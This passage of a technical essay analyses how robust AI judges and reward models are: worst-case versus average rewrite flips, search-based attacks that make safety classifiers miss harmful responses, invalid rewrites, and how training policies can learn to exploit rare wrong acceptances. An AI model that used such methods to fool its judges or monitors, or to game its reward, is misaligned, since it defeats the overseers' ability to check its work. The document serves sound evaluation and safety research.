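$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{t\sim D}\big[\ell(t)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The $q$-norm of the loss is the average loss at $q=1$. As $q$ grows, larger losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest counts. If a flip is a loss of 1 and a stable verdict a loss of 0, an item with flip rate $f$ has the value $f^{1/q}$. A flip rate of 2% then gives 0.02 at $q=1$, 0.68 at $q=10$ and 0.96 at $q=100$. Rice and colleagues assume a smooth loss, so their scale is better suited to a judge that gives scores than to one that only accepts or rejects.

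High values of $q$ are hard to estimate from random samples. An item with a flip rate of 0.1% has a true value of 0.93 at $q=100$, but 100 random rewrites have a 90% chance of containing no flip, and the estimate is then zero. Rice and colleagues solve this by moving the sampling step by step from $D$ towards changes with a high loss. Estimating a measure close to the worst case therefore takes something like a search.

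Robey and colleagues defend a middle ground between the average and worst case by arguing that most of the drawbacks of worst-case methods come from a few rare events. Rice and colleagues similarly argue that the worst case exaggerates the risk from changes that almost never occur. These arguments are reasonable for a camera that meets tilted objects by chance, but less so for a judge that rewards a policy during training, because the policy can repeat a rare rewrite that has earned it a reward.

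There is also a measure that fixes one rewrite for all items and asks how many verdicts it changes. For any $D$ on $T$, the best single rewrite does at least as well as the average one, and choosing a rewrite separately for each item does at least as well again:

$$1 - I(J,D)\ \le\ \max_{t\in T}\Pr_x\big[J(t(x))\neq J(x)\big]\ \le\ 1 - W(J,T).$$

If the middle term is close to the right-hand one, a single change flips the judge's verdict on almost every item. If it is much smaller, different items flip under different changes.

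### Image rotations and prompt formats

Engstrom and colleagues compared random and searched changes in a setting simple enough to search almost completely. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. A person would hardly notice a difference in what the image shows. They tested standard classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs), and tried a full grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift on every image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

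| Change to the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random change | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst in the full grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

MNIST comes closest to an invariance test because its classifier is right on nearly every unchanged image, so its accuracy after a change is roughly an invariance rate. About 95% of its correct answers stay correct after a random rotation and shift, the same figure as in the example of the seemingly safe judge. Only about 26% stay correct under every rotation and shift in the grid.

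The worst-of-ten row indicates how failures are distributed across images. If every MNIST image were equally easy to misclassify, accuracy on the worst of ten random changes would be $0.942^{10}$, or about 55%. The measured 73.3% is higher, so some images are much more fragile than others. Engstrom and colleagues also counted the failures directly and found that most images failed at only a few points of the grid, while a significant fraction failed on a fifth of the grid or more. MNIST therefore partly resembles both Judge C and Judge A, which its average alone would not have shown.

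Improving average accuracy did not always improve worst-case accuracy much. When Engstrom and colleagues trained the ImageNet classifier on randomly rotated and shifted images, its accuracy after one random change rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its worst-case accuracy over the full grid rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. The same training worked far better on MNIST, where worst-case accuracy rose from 26.0% to 95.8%.

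A similar search for language models began with prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only a prompt's format, such as the separator after the word "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization or the style of numbering. They wrote a grammar that generates these formats and treats two formats as equivalent only if they differ in these details alone. Then they measured the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats for a task.

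Testing every format on every example would take too much computation, so Sclar and colleagues treated the search as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, in which each format is one machine. The program keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step, it draws a plausible accuracy for each format from its estimate, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of examples, and updates the estimate. Most tests therefore go to promising formats. Half of the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst.

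The median spread across several open models was 7.5 points with only ten randomly chosen formats per task. Sclar and colleagues call such figures a lower bound, because more formats could only widen the range. The spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats. Each task cost less than ten dollars on average, so searching for bad cases was already cheap in 2023, even through a provider's API.

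The spread is a narrower measure than worst-case invariance because it compares each format's accuracy over a whole task. Two formats with 80% accuracy may get different questions wrong. If their errors don't overlap at all, the model changes between right and wrong on 40% of the questions, but the spread is zero. A search that picks a format for each question separately would find those changes.

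### What a failed search leaves open

One verified flip proves that a judge is not invariant on that item, and anyone with access to the judge can check it. Failed attempts prove invariance on an item only if they cover all of $T$. If a search finds flips on 60% of items, then $W$ is at most 40%. If it finds none but doesn't cover all of $T$, $W$ may be anything from 0% to 100%.

The gradient search by Engstrom and colleagues shows how a failed search can mislead. It had full access to the classifier and took 200 steps, each in the direction that raised its loss fastest. On CIFAR-10 it left accuracy at 62.7%, slightly higher than after a single random change, whereas ten random tries lowered accuracy to 20.1% and the full grid lowered it to 2.8%. A tester who had only the gradient search result could have concluded that the classifier withstands a powerful attack in most cases.

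The gradient search failed because the loss, as a function of angle and shift, has many low peaks and flat regions where a search that only climbs gets stuck. The same kind of search had worked well in earlier studies on small changes to individual pixels, but that success did not carry over to rotations. Similarly, a search that works on one judge or one kind of rewrite may not work on another.

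If $n$ random rewrites of an item produce no flip, the 95% upper bound on its flip rate is about $3/n$, or 3% after 100 rewrites. The true rate could still be one in 100,000, in which case random sampling would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of finding a flip. A search guided by a score may need far fewer.

An any-flip rate should be reported with its search budget, just as an invariance rate should be reported with its $D$. The same judge can have an any-flip rate of 5% after ten calls per item and 50% after a thousand. Comparisons between judges should use the same budget, but even then one judge may look better only because the search finds flips more easily in the other.

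### When a proof is possible

If $T$ is finite and small, the tester can try every rewrite in it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses such a set for judges that compare two responses. It combines both orders of the responses with three versions of the rubric, which makes six conditions per item, including the original. A deterministic judge that gives the same verdict in all six is invariant on that item, with no statistical uncertainty. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* also uses a small set, with three approved rewordings per record.

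With small sets the average also becomes more informative. If $T$ has $N$ rewrites and the tester tries each of them, an item that flips at all flips on at least one in $N$. The share of items that flip somewhere is therefore at most $N$ times the average flip rate:

$$1 - W \le N\,(1 - I).$$

If each item has five rewrites and average invariance is 98%, at most 10% of the items can flip under at least one rewrite. With fifty rewrites, the same average allows every item to flip.

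Most of the sets of variants that a tester can check in full don't matter in training, because the policy doesn't control the order of the responses or the wording of the rubric. Some sets of changes to the response are also small. For example, a tester can give the judge all 120 arrangements of an answer with five bullet points in no particular order. But ten bullet points have more than 3.6 million arrangements, and an answer with twenty words that each have one acceptable synonym has more than a million versions, even if the layout and sentence structure stay the same.

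When $T$ is continuous, as with angles of rotation, a fine grid can still give good evidence. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that accuracy fell only slightly further with a larger grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts. A grid can cover rotations and shifts closely because they have just three dimensions, but there is no comparable grid for the ways of writing a paragraph.

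### Forecasting flips too rare to sample

Extrapolation is a third option between sampling and proof. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to use a test of perhaps a thousand queries to predict whether a language model would do something harmful at least once in tens of thousands. They studied the answers of language models rather than the verdicts of judges, but in principle the method also applies to verdicts.

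It relies on the fact that a query which produced no bad output may still have had some chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, the elicitation probability, for each query. If the $i$-th of $n$ queries has probability $p_i$, the probability of at least one bad output is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

For a judge, $p_i$ would be the probability that the $i$-th rewrite changes the verdict. A tester could read it from the probability that the judge's model assigns to the word "accept", if the provider reveals it, or estimate it from many repeated calls. A rewrite that raises the probability of acceptance from one in a billion to one in ten thousand leaves the verdict unchanged, but the increase helps predict what a larger sample would contain.

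Next comes the extrapolation. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it follows a power law of the form

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}.$$

They estimate $C$ and $c$ from the ten highest values in the test and use them to predict $Q(n)$ for a much larger $n$. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor.

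Suppose a judge is tested on 1,000 rewrites of rejected answers. One rewrite in 100 has an acceptance probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size, when the number of rewrites grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the forecast acceptance probability is 0.2% for the best of 10,000 rewrites (an exponent of 2.67), 1.7% for the best of 100,000 (1.78), and 6.5% for the best of a million. The original test would almost certainly have shown no flips, and its 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the average flip rate would have been correct.

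Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then checked their forecasts against actual samples. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values instead of only the highest ones. Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten gives some estimate of the tail, whereas a conventional test with no failures gives none.

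The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test, and that nobody chooses them based on earlier results. A search breaks the second assumption, and a policy in training breaks both. The fit also depends on only ten values, so one unusual value can shift the whole forecast. And the extrapolation can't account for kinds of rewrite that never occur in the sample. A low forecast is therefore evidence only about large random samples from $D$, but a high forecast is also a warning about searches, since a search can always begin by sampling.

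### Measured gaps for judges

So far, few published studies compare weak and strong searches on the same judge, and most of those test safety judges, which decide whether a response is harmful. A flip in these studies usually means that the judge stops recognizing a harmful response. Such a flip would be upward if a developer rewarded responses judged harmless.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reports that crude edits flipped at most 6.7% of a dedicated safety classifier's correct detections, while a search guided by the classifier's weights flipped 21 of 30 (70%). The 6.7% is one case out of 15, so the true rate could be as high as 32%. The 95% interval for the guided search, 54% to 86%, is still clearly higher. The guided search differed from the crude edits in its access to the weights as well as in effort. Its budget was small by the standards of its method, so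 Gao treats the 70% as a lower bound.

Gao also tested the classifier and three small general-purpose models as judges, using the same four simple edits. The columns below show, in percent, the mean of the four published flip rates, the highest of the four, and the share of items that at least one edit flipped.

| Judge | Mean of four edits | Best single edit | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
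| Dedicated classifier | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.4 | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.4 | 87.5 | 100 |

Even with four edits, the any-flip rate is well above the mean for every judge, but for different reasons. For Qwen2.5-7B, the other three edits flipped no items that the most effective one had missed. For the classifier, the four separate rates add up to 3.8% and the combined rate is 3.4%, so the edits flipped almost entirely different items. Further edits would probably have flipped more, which is consistent with the guided search result. The classifier's low average is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the same few items had failed every time. The figures for the Qwen models are imprecise because they are based on only 47 and 16 detections.

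*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety judge called WildGuard missed 2% of harmful responses in their original form, 2% to 12% after changes of style, and all of them under two of three deliberate attacks. These are rates of missed harm, not flip rates, but the two are almost the same here because WildGuard missed only 2% originally. WildGuard was also the most accurate of the four judges before any changes, so neither its accuracy nor its stability under changes of style indicated that it would fail under attack.

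The order was different for the classifier that Gao also tested. In the main comparison by Eiras and colleagues, its rate of missed harm rose from 12% to as much as 36% after style changes, but only to 24% under the attacks. A deliberate attack isn't necessarily the worst case, so a tester who wants an any-flip rate should count innocent changes too. When Eiras and colleagues made one of the attacks more extreme, the classifier's rate of missed harm reached 94%, so its apparent resistance depended on the strength of the attack.

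The third comparison separates the effect of trying many variations from the effect of choosing them adaptively. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI judges that reviewed research papers. For four of them, keeping the best results from 25 rounds of random style edits produced 84% to 92% of the score increase produced by choosing edits adaptively. The increases from adaptive choice ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. For the fifth judge, o3-mini, the share was 42%, but its scores barely rose under either method. The study measured scores, so it does not show how many accept-or-reject verdicts would have changed.

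Yang and colleagues emphasize the advantage of the adaptive method, which achieved the highest score with every judge. But the advantage was small with four of the judges, and this is more troubling for a developer. Most of the increase required no knowledge of the judge's weaknesses, only a supply of variations and a rule that kept whichever scored highest. Best-of-$n$ selection uses the same rule.

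## When a flip found by search is not a real flip

An any-flip rate counts against a judge only if the flips are genuine, meaning that the judge reacted to wording alone. But a search keeps every rewrite that changes the verdict. Some rewrites may have changed the meaning of the answer, so that the new verdict is correct, and in other cases the judge may have happened to answer differently on that call. The main objection to worst-case figures is that a search selects for these faults in the test as well as for weaknesses in the judge.

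The first fault is rarely a problem for rotated images, since a seven turned by 30 degrees is still a seven. It is harder to avoid with text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so someone has to decide whether a rewrite has kept what matters.

### Rewrites that change the meaning

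A thesaurus program might turn "Dolphin and shark." into "Dolphin and swindler.", because "shark" can also mean a swindler. A judge that accepts the first answer and rejects the second is correct, but an automatic test records a flip.

A few such invalid rewrites can outweigh everything else in the results. Suppose 95% of rewrites are valid and flip 1% of verdicts, while 5% are invalid and flip 50%. Out of 10,000 rewrites, the 9,500 valid ones produce 95 flips and the 500 invalid ones produce 250. The raw flip rate is then 3.45% instead of 1%, and about 72% of the flips are correct reactions to a changed meaning. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of rewrites is invalid, and valid and invalid rewrites flip verdicts at rates $a$ and $b$, the share of flips that come from invalid rewrites is

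$$\frac{\varepsilon b}{\varepsilon b + (1-\varepsilon)a}.$$

The share of flips that are false alarms grows as the judge improves. With $a = 0.1\%$, it is 96%. A judge that never reacted to mere wording would still have a raw flip rate of 2.5%, while one that accepted everything would have a rate of zero. The any-flip rate exaggerates the problem further. If every item has these rates and the tester tries 100 random rewrites of each, the judge that never reacts to mere wording flips at least once on 92% of items.

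An invalid share of 5% is realistic for ordinary paraphrases that have passed a check. Faghih and colleagues had one language model confirm that each paraphrase asked for the same information and a second confirm that each version implied the other. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions were the same in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. Unchecked paraphrases can be much worse. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, researchers inspected 50 paraphrases from each of three models and found that 96%, 78% and 62% were equivalent to the original.

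*Brittlebench* (2026) reports a far lower figure. A language model checked 2,400 altered benchmark questions and found that only five (0.2%) had lost crucial information. Its verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts 94% of the time. Because the model accepted almost every question, most of the disagreements were probably over questions that it accepted and people rejected, so the invalid share may be closer to 6% than to 0.2%.

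False alarms are also common among actual test failures. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, 38% of the violations that people checked were false alarms (they checked 967 according to the paper, or 937 according to Terragni's later column). The most frequent cause was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one typing-error rule changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" The share of false alarms is lower than the 72% in the example partly because the models in that study failed far more tests, and many of those failures were real faults. With a more consistent judge, the share is likely to be larger.

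There is some evidence that invalid rewrites do not explain all flips. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests twice in *MAWILE*, a workbench for testing judges, using a different language model to write the rewrites each time. The flip rates differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average. If most flips had come from one model's rewriting mistakes, switching models should have changed the rates more, unless both models made the same mistakes. However, the researchers did not search for flips in this experiment.

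### A search also finds the checker's mistakes

Testers usually guard against invalid rewrites with an equivalence checker, a program or language model meant to reject any rewrite that changes the meaning. Finding that only 5% of passing rewrites in a random sample are invalid doesn't show that the checker is good enough for a search, because 5% is an average-case figure and a search looks for rewrites that both pass the checker and change the verdict. In the example, an invalid rewrite that passes is fifty times as likely to change the verdict as a valid one. A search that builds on its successes will therefore move towards the kinds of change that the checker misses. If this raises the invalid share from 5% to 20%, the share of flips that are false rises from 72% to 93%.

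Researchers encountered this problem when testing text classifiers, such as programs that label film reviews as positive or negative. A method called TextFooler replaced words with supposed synonyms until the label changed. Its checker compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or sentence, and required a minimum similarity. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of a second method, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one change counted as a success for TextFooler, a "riveting" film became "baffling" and its "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the new words made the review negative.

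Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but added a grammar checker and raised the similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. Across five datasets, the success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. When they removed only the word-similarity check, the rate rose again to 53–87%. Most of the apparent fragility therefore depended on how strict that one check was.

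Different checks had also distorted the comparison between TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler's reported success rate had been higher, but with identical checks GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, at 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict thresholds. TextFooler's earlier lead came from looser checks, not a better search. Comparing any-flip rates for judges also requires the same checker and the same search budget.

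Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested four such methods by showing crowd workers individual word changes in context. The workers judged that 24% of TextFooler's changes kept the meaning, compared with only 3% for a method called BAE. A successful attack usually changes several words, and it keeps the meaning only if every change does. If each change has a 24% chance of keeping the meaning, three independent changes all keep it only 1.4% of the time. With this kind of calculation, Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 1% and 4% of successful attacks kept the meaning. The true share could be higher if good substitutions tend to occur in the same texts.

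They also found that all four methods favoured replacement words with low similarity scores, as one would expect when a search runs against a checker. A high threshold on the wrong measure did not prevent this. BAE had to meet a stricter standard of sentence similarity than TextFooler, yet its substitutions were the worst of the four. But Hauser and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues' strict thresholds also exclude changes that people accept. The 5% to 15% success rate therefore probably understates how fragile the classifiers were, even though the original rate overstated it.

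Part of the trouble was that many of the substituted synonyms did not fit the context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) analysed 26,600 replacements made by a method that used a dictionary of synonyms. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% matched one of its other senses. For example, in "I highly recommend it", "commend" would fit but "urge" would not. The figures are approximate because an automatic tool identified the senses.

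Modern language models understand context much better than these checkers did, but rewrites found by search still cause difficulties. *SPARTA* (2025) compared several automatic checks with hand labels for 310 pairs of original and adversarial prompts. The best, which combined a language model with simpler filters, reached an F1 score of 0.749. F1 combines precision, the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds. If the two were equal here, about a quarter of the positive verdicts would be wrong. This suggests that a checker's performance on random rewrites is a poor guide to its performance on rewrites found by search, although the score is not directly comparable with the 92% to 98% that Faghih and colleagues report for ordinary paraphrases.

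A tester should therefore have people check the flips, not just a random sample of rewrites. In the worked example, about 72 of 100 flips are invalid, compared with about five of 100 random rewrites. The tester should ask whether the change preserved the meaning, because Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ in only a few words. If the first flip found on an item is invalid, the search on that item should resume, since counting the item as stable at that point would replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

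### Flips that happen by chance

Suppose each call has a 1% chance of returning something other than the judge's usual verdict, whatever the wording. A search that makes 100 attempts on an item then has a

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

chance of at least one accidental flip. (The repeat noise, which compares two calls, would then be just under 2%.) If the noise is concentrated on a few borderline items, fewer items will flip by accident, but a long search will find nearly all of them.

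Scores have the same problem. If a judge's scores for one answer scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 100 harmless rewrites will score about 0.5 points above the average by luck alone.

To rule out luck, the tester should call the judge again on both versions after the search has ended. The call that first produced the flip must not count, because the search chose it for its result. With 1% noise, an accidental flip has a 1% chance of reappearing on one fresh call, and about one chance in 100,000 of winning a majority of five. The original needs fresh calls too, because if its first verdict was an accident, almost every rewrite would seem to flip it. Alternating between the two versions also helps, so that an update by the provider doesn't affect one more than the other.

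Five calls to the judge are too few to test a borderline answer. If the judge accepts an answer 40% of the time, a majority of five calls will reject the original and accept an identical copy in about 22% of tests. Calling the judge 50 times on each version and comparing the acceptance rates is safer. Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points only about one time in twenty.

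Hassell and colleagues repeat the calls on unmodified items before they test any rewrites. In a comparison of answers from AI search assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a repeat flip rate of 5.3% and flipped on 10.5% of one set of rewrites, so noise could account for about half of its flips. Google's small Gemma 3 4B had a repeat flip rate of 0.3% but flipped on 16.0% of the same rewrites, and noise explains almost none of those flips. A tester who checked only repeatability would have preferred Gemma, even though it flipped more often on the rewrites.

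### Three questions about every test

SANE, a system Ludwick and Hsiao released in October 2026, designs tests for a judge based on the judge's description. Some tests require the judge's score to stay the same, and others require it to move in a stated direction. Ludwick and Hsiao count a test as valid only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

A flip found by search can be spurious for three reasons. First, the test may not suit the criterion. For example, adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. Second, the new text may not carry out the intended change, as when a supposed paraphrase leaves out a fact. Third, the expected relation may not hold in this case. Changing the order of a list normally does not affect its correctness, but it does if a later sentence refers to "the first item".

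If $A$, $Z$ and $I$ stand for a yes to each question in turn, the probability of a valid test is

$$\Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z).$$

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests for both. The table gives the percentage of tests that passed each question, among those that had passed the previous questions.

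| Question | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test suit the criterion? | 81.2 | 71.4 |
| Does the text carry out the change? | 70.8 | 86.0 |
| Does the relation hold in this case? | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| All three | 56.8 | 60.6 |

About two in five automatically written tests were invalid with either system, even though neither had searched for flips. The causes differed. The harness uses simple changes that a model can usually carry out, but they don't always suit the judge. SANE's changes suit the judge more often but are harder to carry out.

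SANE's advantage is the number of tests it can design. Ludwick and Hsiao grouped ten cases of each kind of test into a family and kept the families in which at least six cases were valid. This left 77 families for SANE and 21 for the harness, of which 31 and 10 detected at least one fault. When they required all ten cases to be valid, the numbers that detected a fault fell to 8 and 7, so the advantage depends heavily on tolerating some invalid cases within a family. (The invalid cases themselves never count as faults.)

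They also ranked 11 judge models by the share of faithfulness tests they passed and compared that ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness. The harness had only 55 valid cases for this comparison, while SANE had 165, which may explain part of the gap. SANE's result is encouraging, but it does not support premise 4, that a stable verdict tracks quality, because the judges were also scored on tests in which the verdict was supposed to change.

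The validity figures also depend on the checker. A panel of three calls to GPT-5.2 decided each question by majority, without any human labels, and three calls to the same model are likely to share mistakes. When Dev and colleagues reviewed the harness's own rewrites on three benchmarks, they saw no need to edit any, whereas the panel judged that 14% of the harness's suitable tests did not carry out the change. The models and tasks differed, but the gap suggests that either the people were lenient or the panel was strict. On a harder task, in which a model was supposed to make an AI agent's work worse, people edited 14 of 16 transcripts, mainly because that model's safety training interfered.

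Ludwick and Hsiao called each judge only once per input. A family counts as detecting a fault if any of its valid cases fails. If noise made 1% of cases fail, about 10% of families would therefore appear to detect a fault by chance. That would be roughly 7 of SANE's 77 families, far fewer than the 31 observed, but some of the 31 may still be due to noise.

### Invalid rewrites that still earn a reward

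The objection shows that a tester should discard invalid rewrites before calculating an invariance rate. But those rewrites may still do harm in training. The judge rewards a policy for the answer it gives, whether or not that answer means the same as an earlier one. An upward flip is dangerous if the new answer is wrong, and an equivalence checker does not test for that.

The invented cases below all go from rejection to acceptance, for a judge that should accept an answer if it names two ocean animals.

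| Rejected | Accepted | Same meaning? | Counts as a flip? | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and camel. | The same words in ten pairs of quotation marks | Yes | Yes | Rewards a wrong answer |
| Dolphin and camel. | Dolphin and sea camel. | No | No | Rewards a wrong answer |
| Dolphin and camel. | Dolphin and seal. | No | No | Rewards a right answer |
| Dolphin anw shark. | Dolphin and shark. | Yes | Yes | Rewards a right answer |

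The "sea camel" is an invalid rewrite, so a careful tester removes it from the invariance score. But the animal does not exist, and a policy that invents one will still be rewarded. By contrast, the flip in the last row is genuine and shows that the judge is inconsistent, but it does not reward a mistake. Anyone who reviews the upward flips from a search should therefore record both whether the new answer deserves acceptance and whether its meaning has changed. Wrong answers among the discarded rewrites belong in a separate count of the judge's false acceptances.

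That count is unlikely to be zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges and other verifiers in reinforcement learning, finds that model-based verifiers tend to accept too much and that their wrong acceptances are often exploitable.

Invalid rewrites can also hide errors without producing a flip. If a rewrite turns a right answer into a wrong one and the judge accepts both, a test that doesn't check the rewrites counts the verdict as stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues more generally that a judge can be stable and still miss a change in what it is supposed to measure. Hassell and colleagues tested this by deliberately making accepted solutions to school mathematics problems worse. The judges detected between 9% and 68% of these changes, depending on the judge and on the model that wrote the changes. On the same problems, rewrites meant to preserve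 the meaning flipped at most 3.9% of verdicts.

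## Why rare flips can become common under optimization

Flips that are rare in sampling can become common during optimization because the policy writes more of whatever earns a reward. If the judge stays the same throughout a run, an answer that fools it at the last step would also have fooled it at the first, so only the frequency of such answers changes. Premise 2 of the argument for a safe reward, that rare flips stay rare during optimization, can therefore fail.

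The dangerous flips are upward flips on wrong answers, as when quotation marks get "Dolphin and camel." accepted. Let $F$ be the set of all wrong answers that the judge accepts, including those accepted because of such flips. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that fall in $F$, and $q$ the share of the trained policy's answers that do. Premise 2 requires $q$ to stay close to $p$.

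### Three distributions

An invariance test measures how often the judge's verdict flips on the tester's rewrites. During training, the judge scores the policy's answers, which change as the policy learns. The flip rate on the rewrites limits the flip rate on the trained policy's answers only if the rewrites cover the kinds of answer the policy writes and training doesn't change the policy much.

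Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, make this exact for reward models. Let $D$ be the distribution of the texts on which somebody measured the judge's error, and $\pi$ the trained policy. The coverage coefficient is

$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

It equals 1 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the policy often writes what the tester rarely sampled. The average error on the policy's answers is at most $C$ times the root-mean-square error on $D$. An accept-or-reject judge is off by either 0 or 1, so if it wrongly accepts a share $p_D$ of the tester's texts, the same argument gives

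$$q \le C\sqrt{p_D}.$$

With $p_D = 0.1\%$ and $C = 10$, the trained policy could have up to 32% of its answers wrongly accepted. The bound is loose, since it allows 3.2% even when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the tester's. It gives no guarantee if the policy writes anything that the tester's source could never produce, because $C is then infinite. For example, a library of paraphrases and typing errors contains no answers inside ten pairs of quotation marks, so the judge's error rate on that library doesn't limit how often it wrongly accepts answers from a policy that learns to write them.

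Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into a factor for the prompts and a factor for the answers. If each factor is 3, the coefficient can reach 9. The rest of the argument assumes that a tester has sampled the starting policy on the training prompts and knows $p$, so only how much the policy changes from there matters.

### How far the policy has to move

KL divergence measures this movement. It is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become:

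$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. To connect this with $p$ and $q$, sort all possible answers into two bins, $F$ and everything else. Within each bin, the log-sum inequality says that the sum is at least what one would get by treating the whole bin as a single answer. The bin $F$ therefore contributes at least $q\log(q/p)$, and the other contributes at least $(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$. Adding the two gives

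$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

The left side is the binary KL divergence between $q$ and $p$. The proofs in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) use the same principle, that discarding detail can't increase a KL divergence.

The table shows the least KL, in nats, that a policy needs to raise its share of wrongly accepted answers from $p$ to $q$.

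| Share at the start, $p$ | $q$ = 10% | $q$ = 50% | $q$ = 90% | $q$ near 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001% | 1.1 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

Making wrong acceptances rarer gives little protection, because the KL divergence needed to make them common grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. If they are ten times rarer, reaching a rate of 50% takes only about 1.2 more nats. By the rule of $3/n$, a tester needs ten times as many answers without a wrong acceptance to confirm that improvement.

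These figures are for whole answers. In an answer of 500 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time), 2.8 nats is less than 0.006 nats per token, so a large change can look negligible in a training log that records KL per token. Averaging over prompts can also hide a large change. A policy with an average KL of 0.5 nats may have moved by 6.9 nats on 7% of prompts and not at all on the others. On those 7%, a wrong answer that started at a probability of 0.1% could now be almost the only answer the policy gives.

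### What the bound cannot exclude

The inequality gives only an upper bound on the share of the trained policy's answers that are wrongly accepted. If $p$ is 0.1% and the total KL is 0.37 nats, that share is at most about 10%. With a KL of 2.8 nats, the inequality doesn't rule out a share of 50%. That doesn't make 50% likely, since the KL may come from better reasoning or from a change of tone that the judge ignores.

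The bound is tight, though. A policy reaches $q$ at exactly the value in the table if it raises the probability of everything in $F$ by one common factor and lowers the probability of everything else by another. Whether training produces a policy like this depends on which answers the judge rewards and which of those the policy samples.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example of why the distance a policy moves isn't enough to rank its risk. Three outputs start out equally likely and are all worthless, but the scorer wrongly gives the second one full marks. One policy moves 0.280 nats, mostly towards the first output, and its undeserved average score falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another moves only 0.013 nats, towards the second output, and its undeserved average score rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

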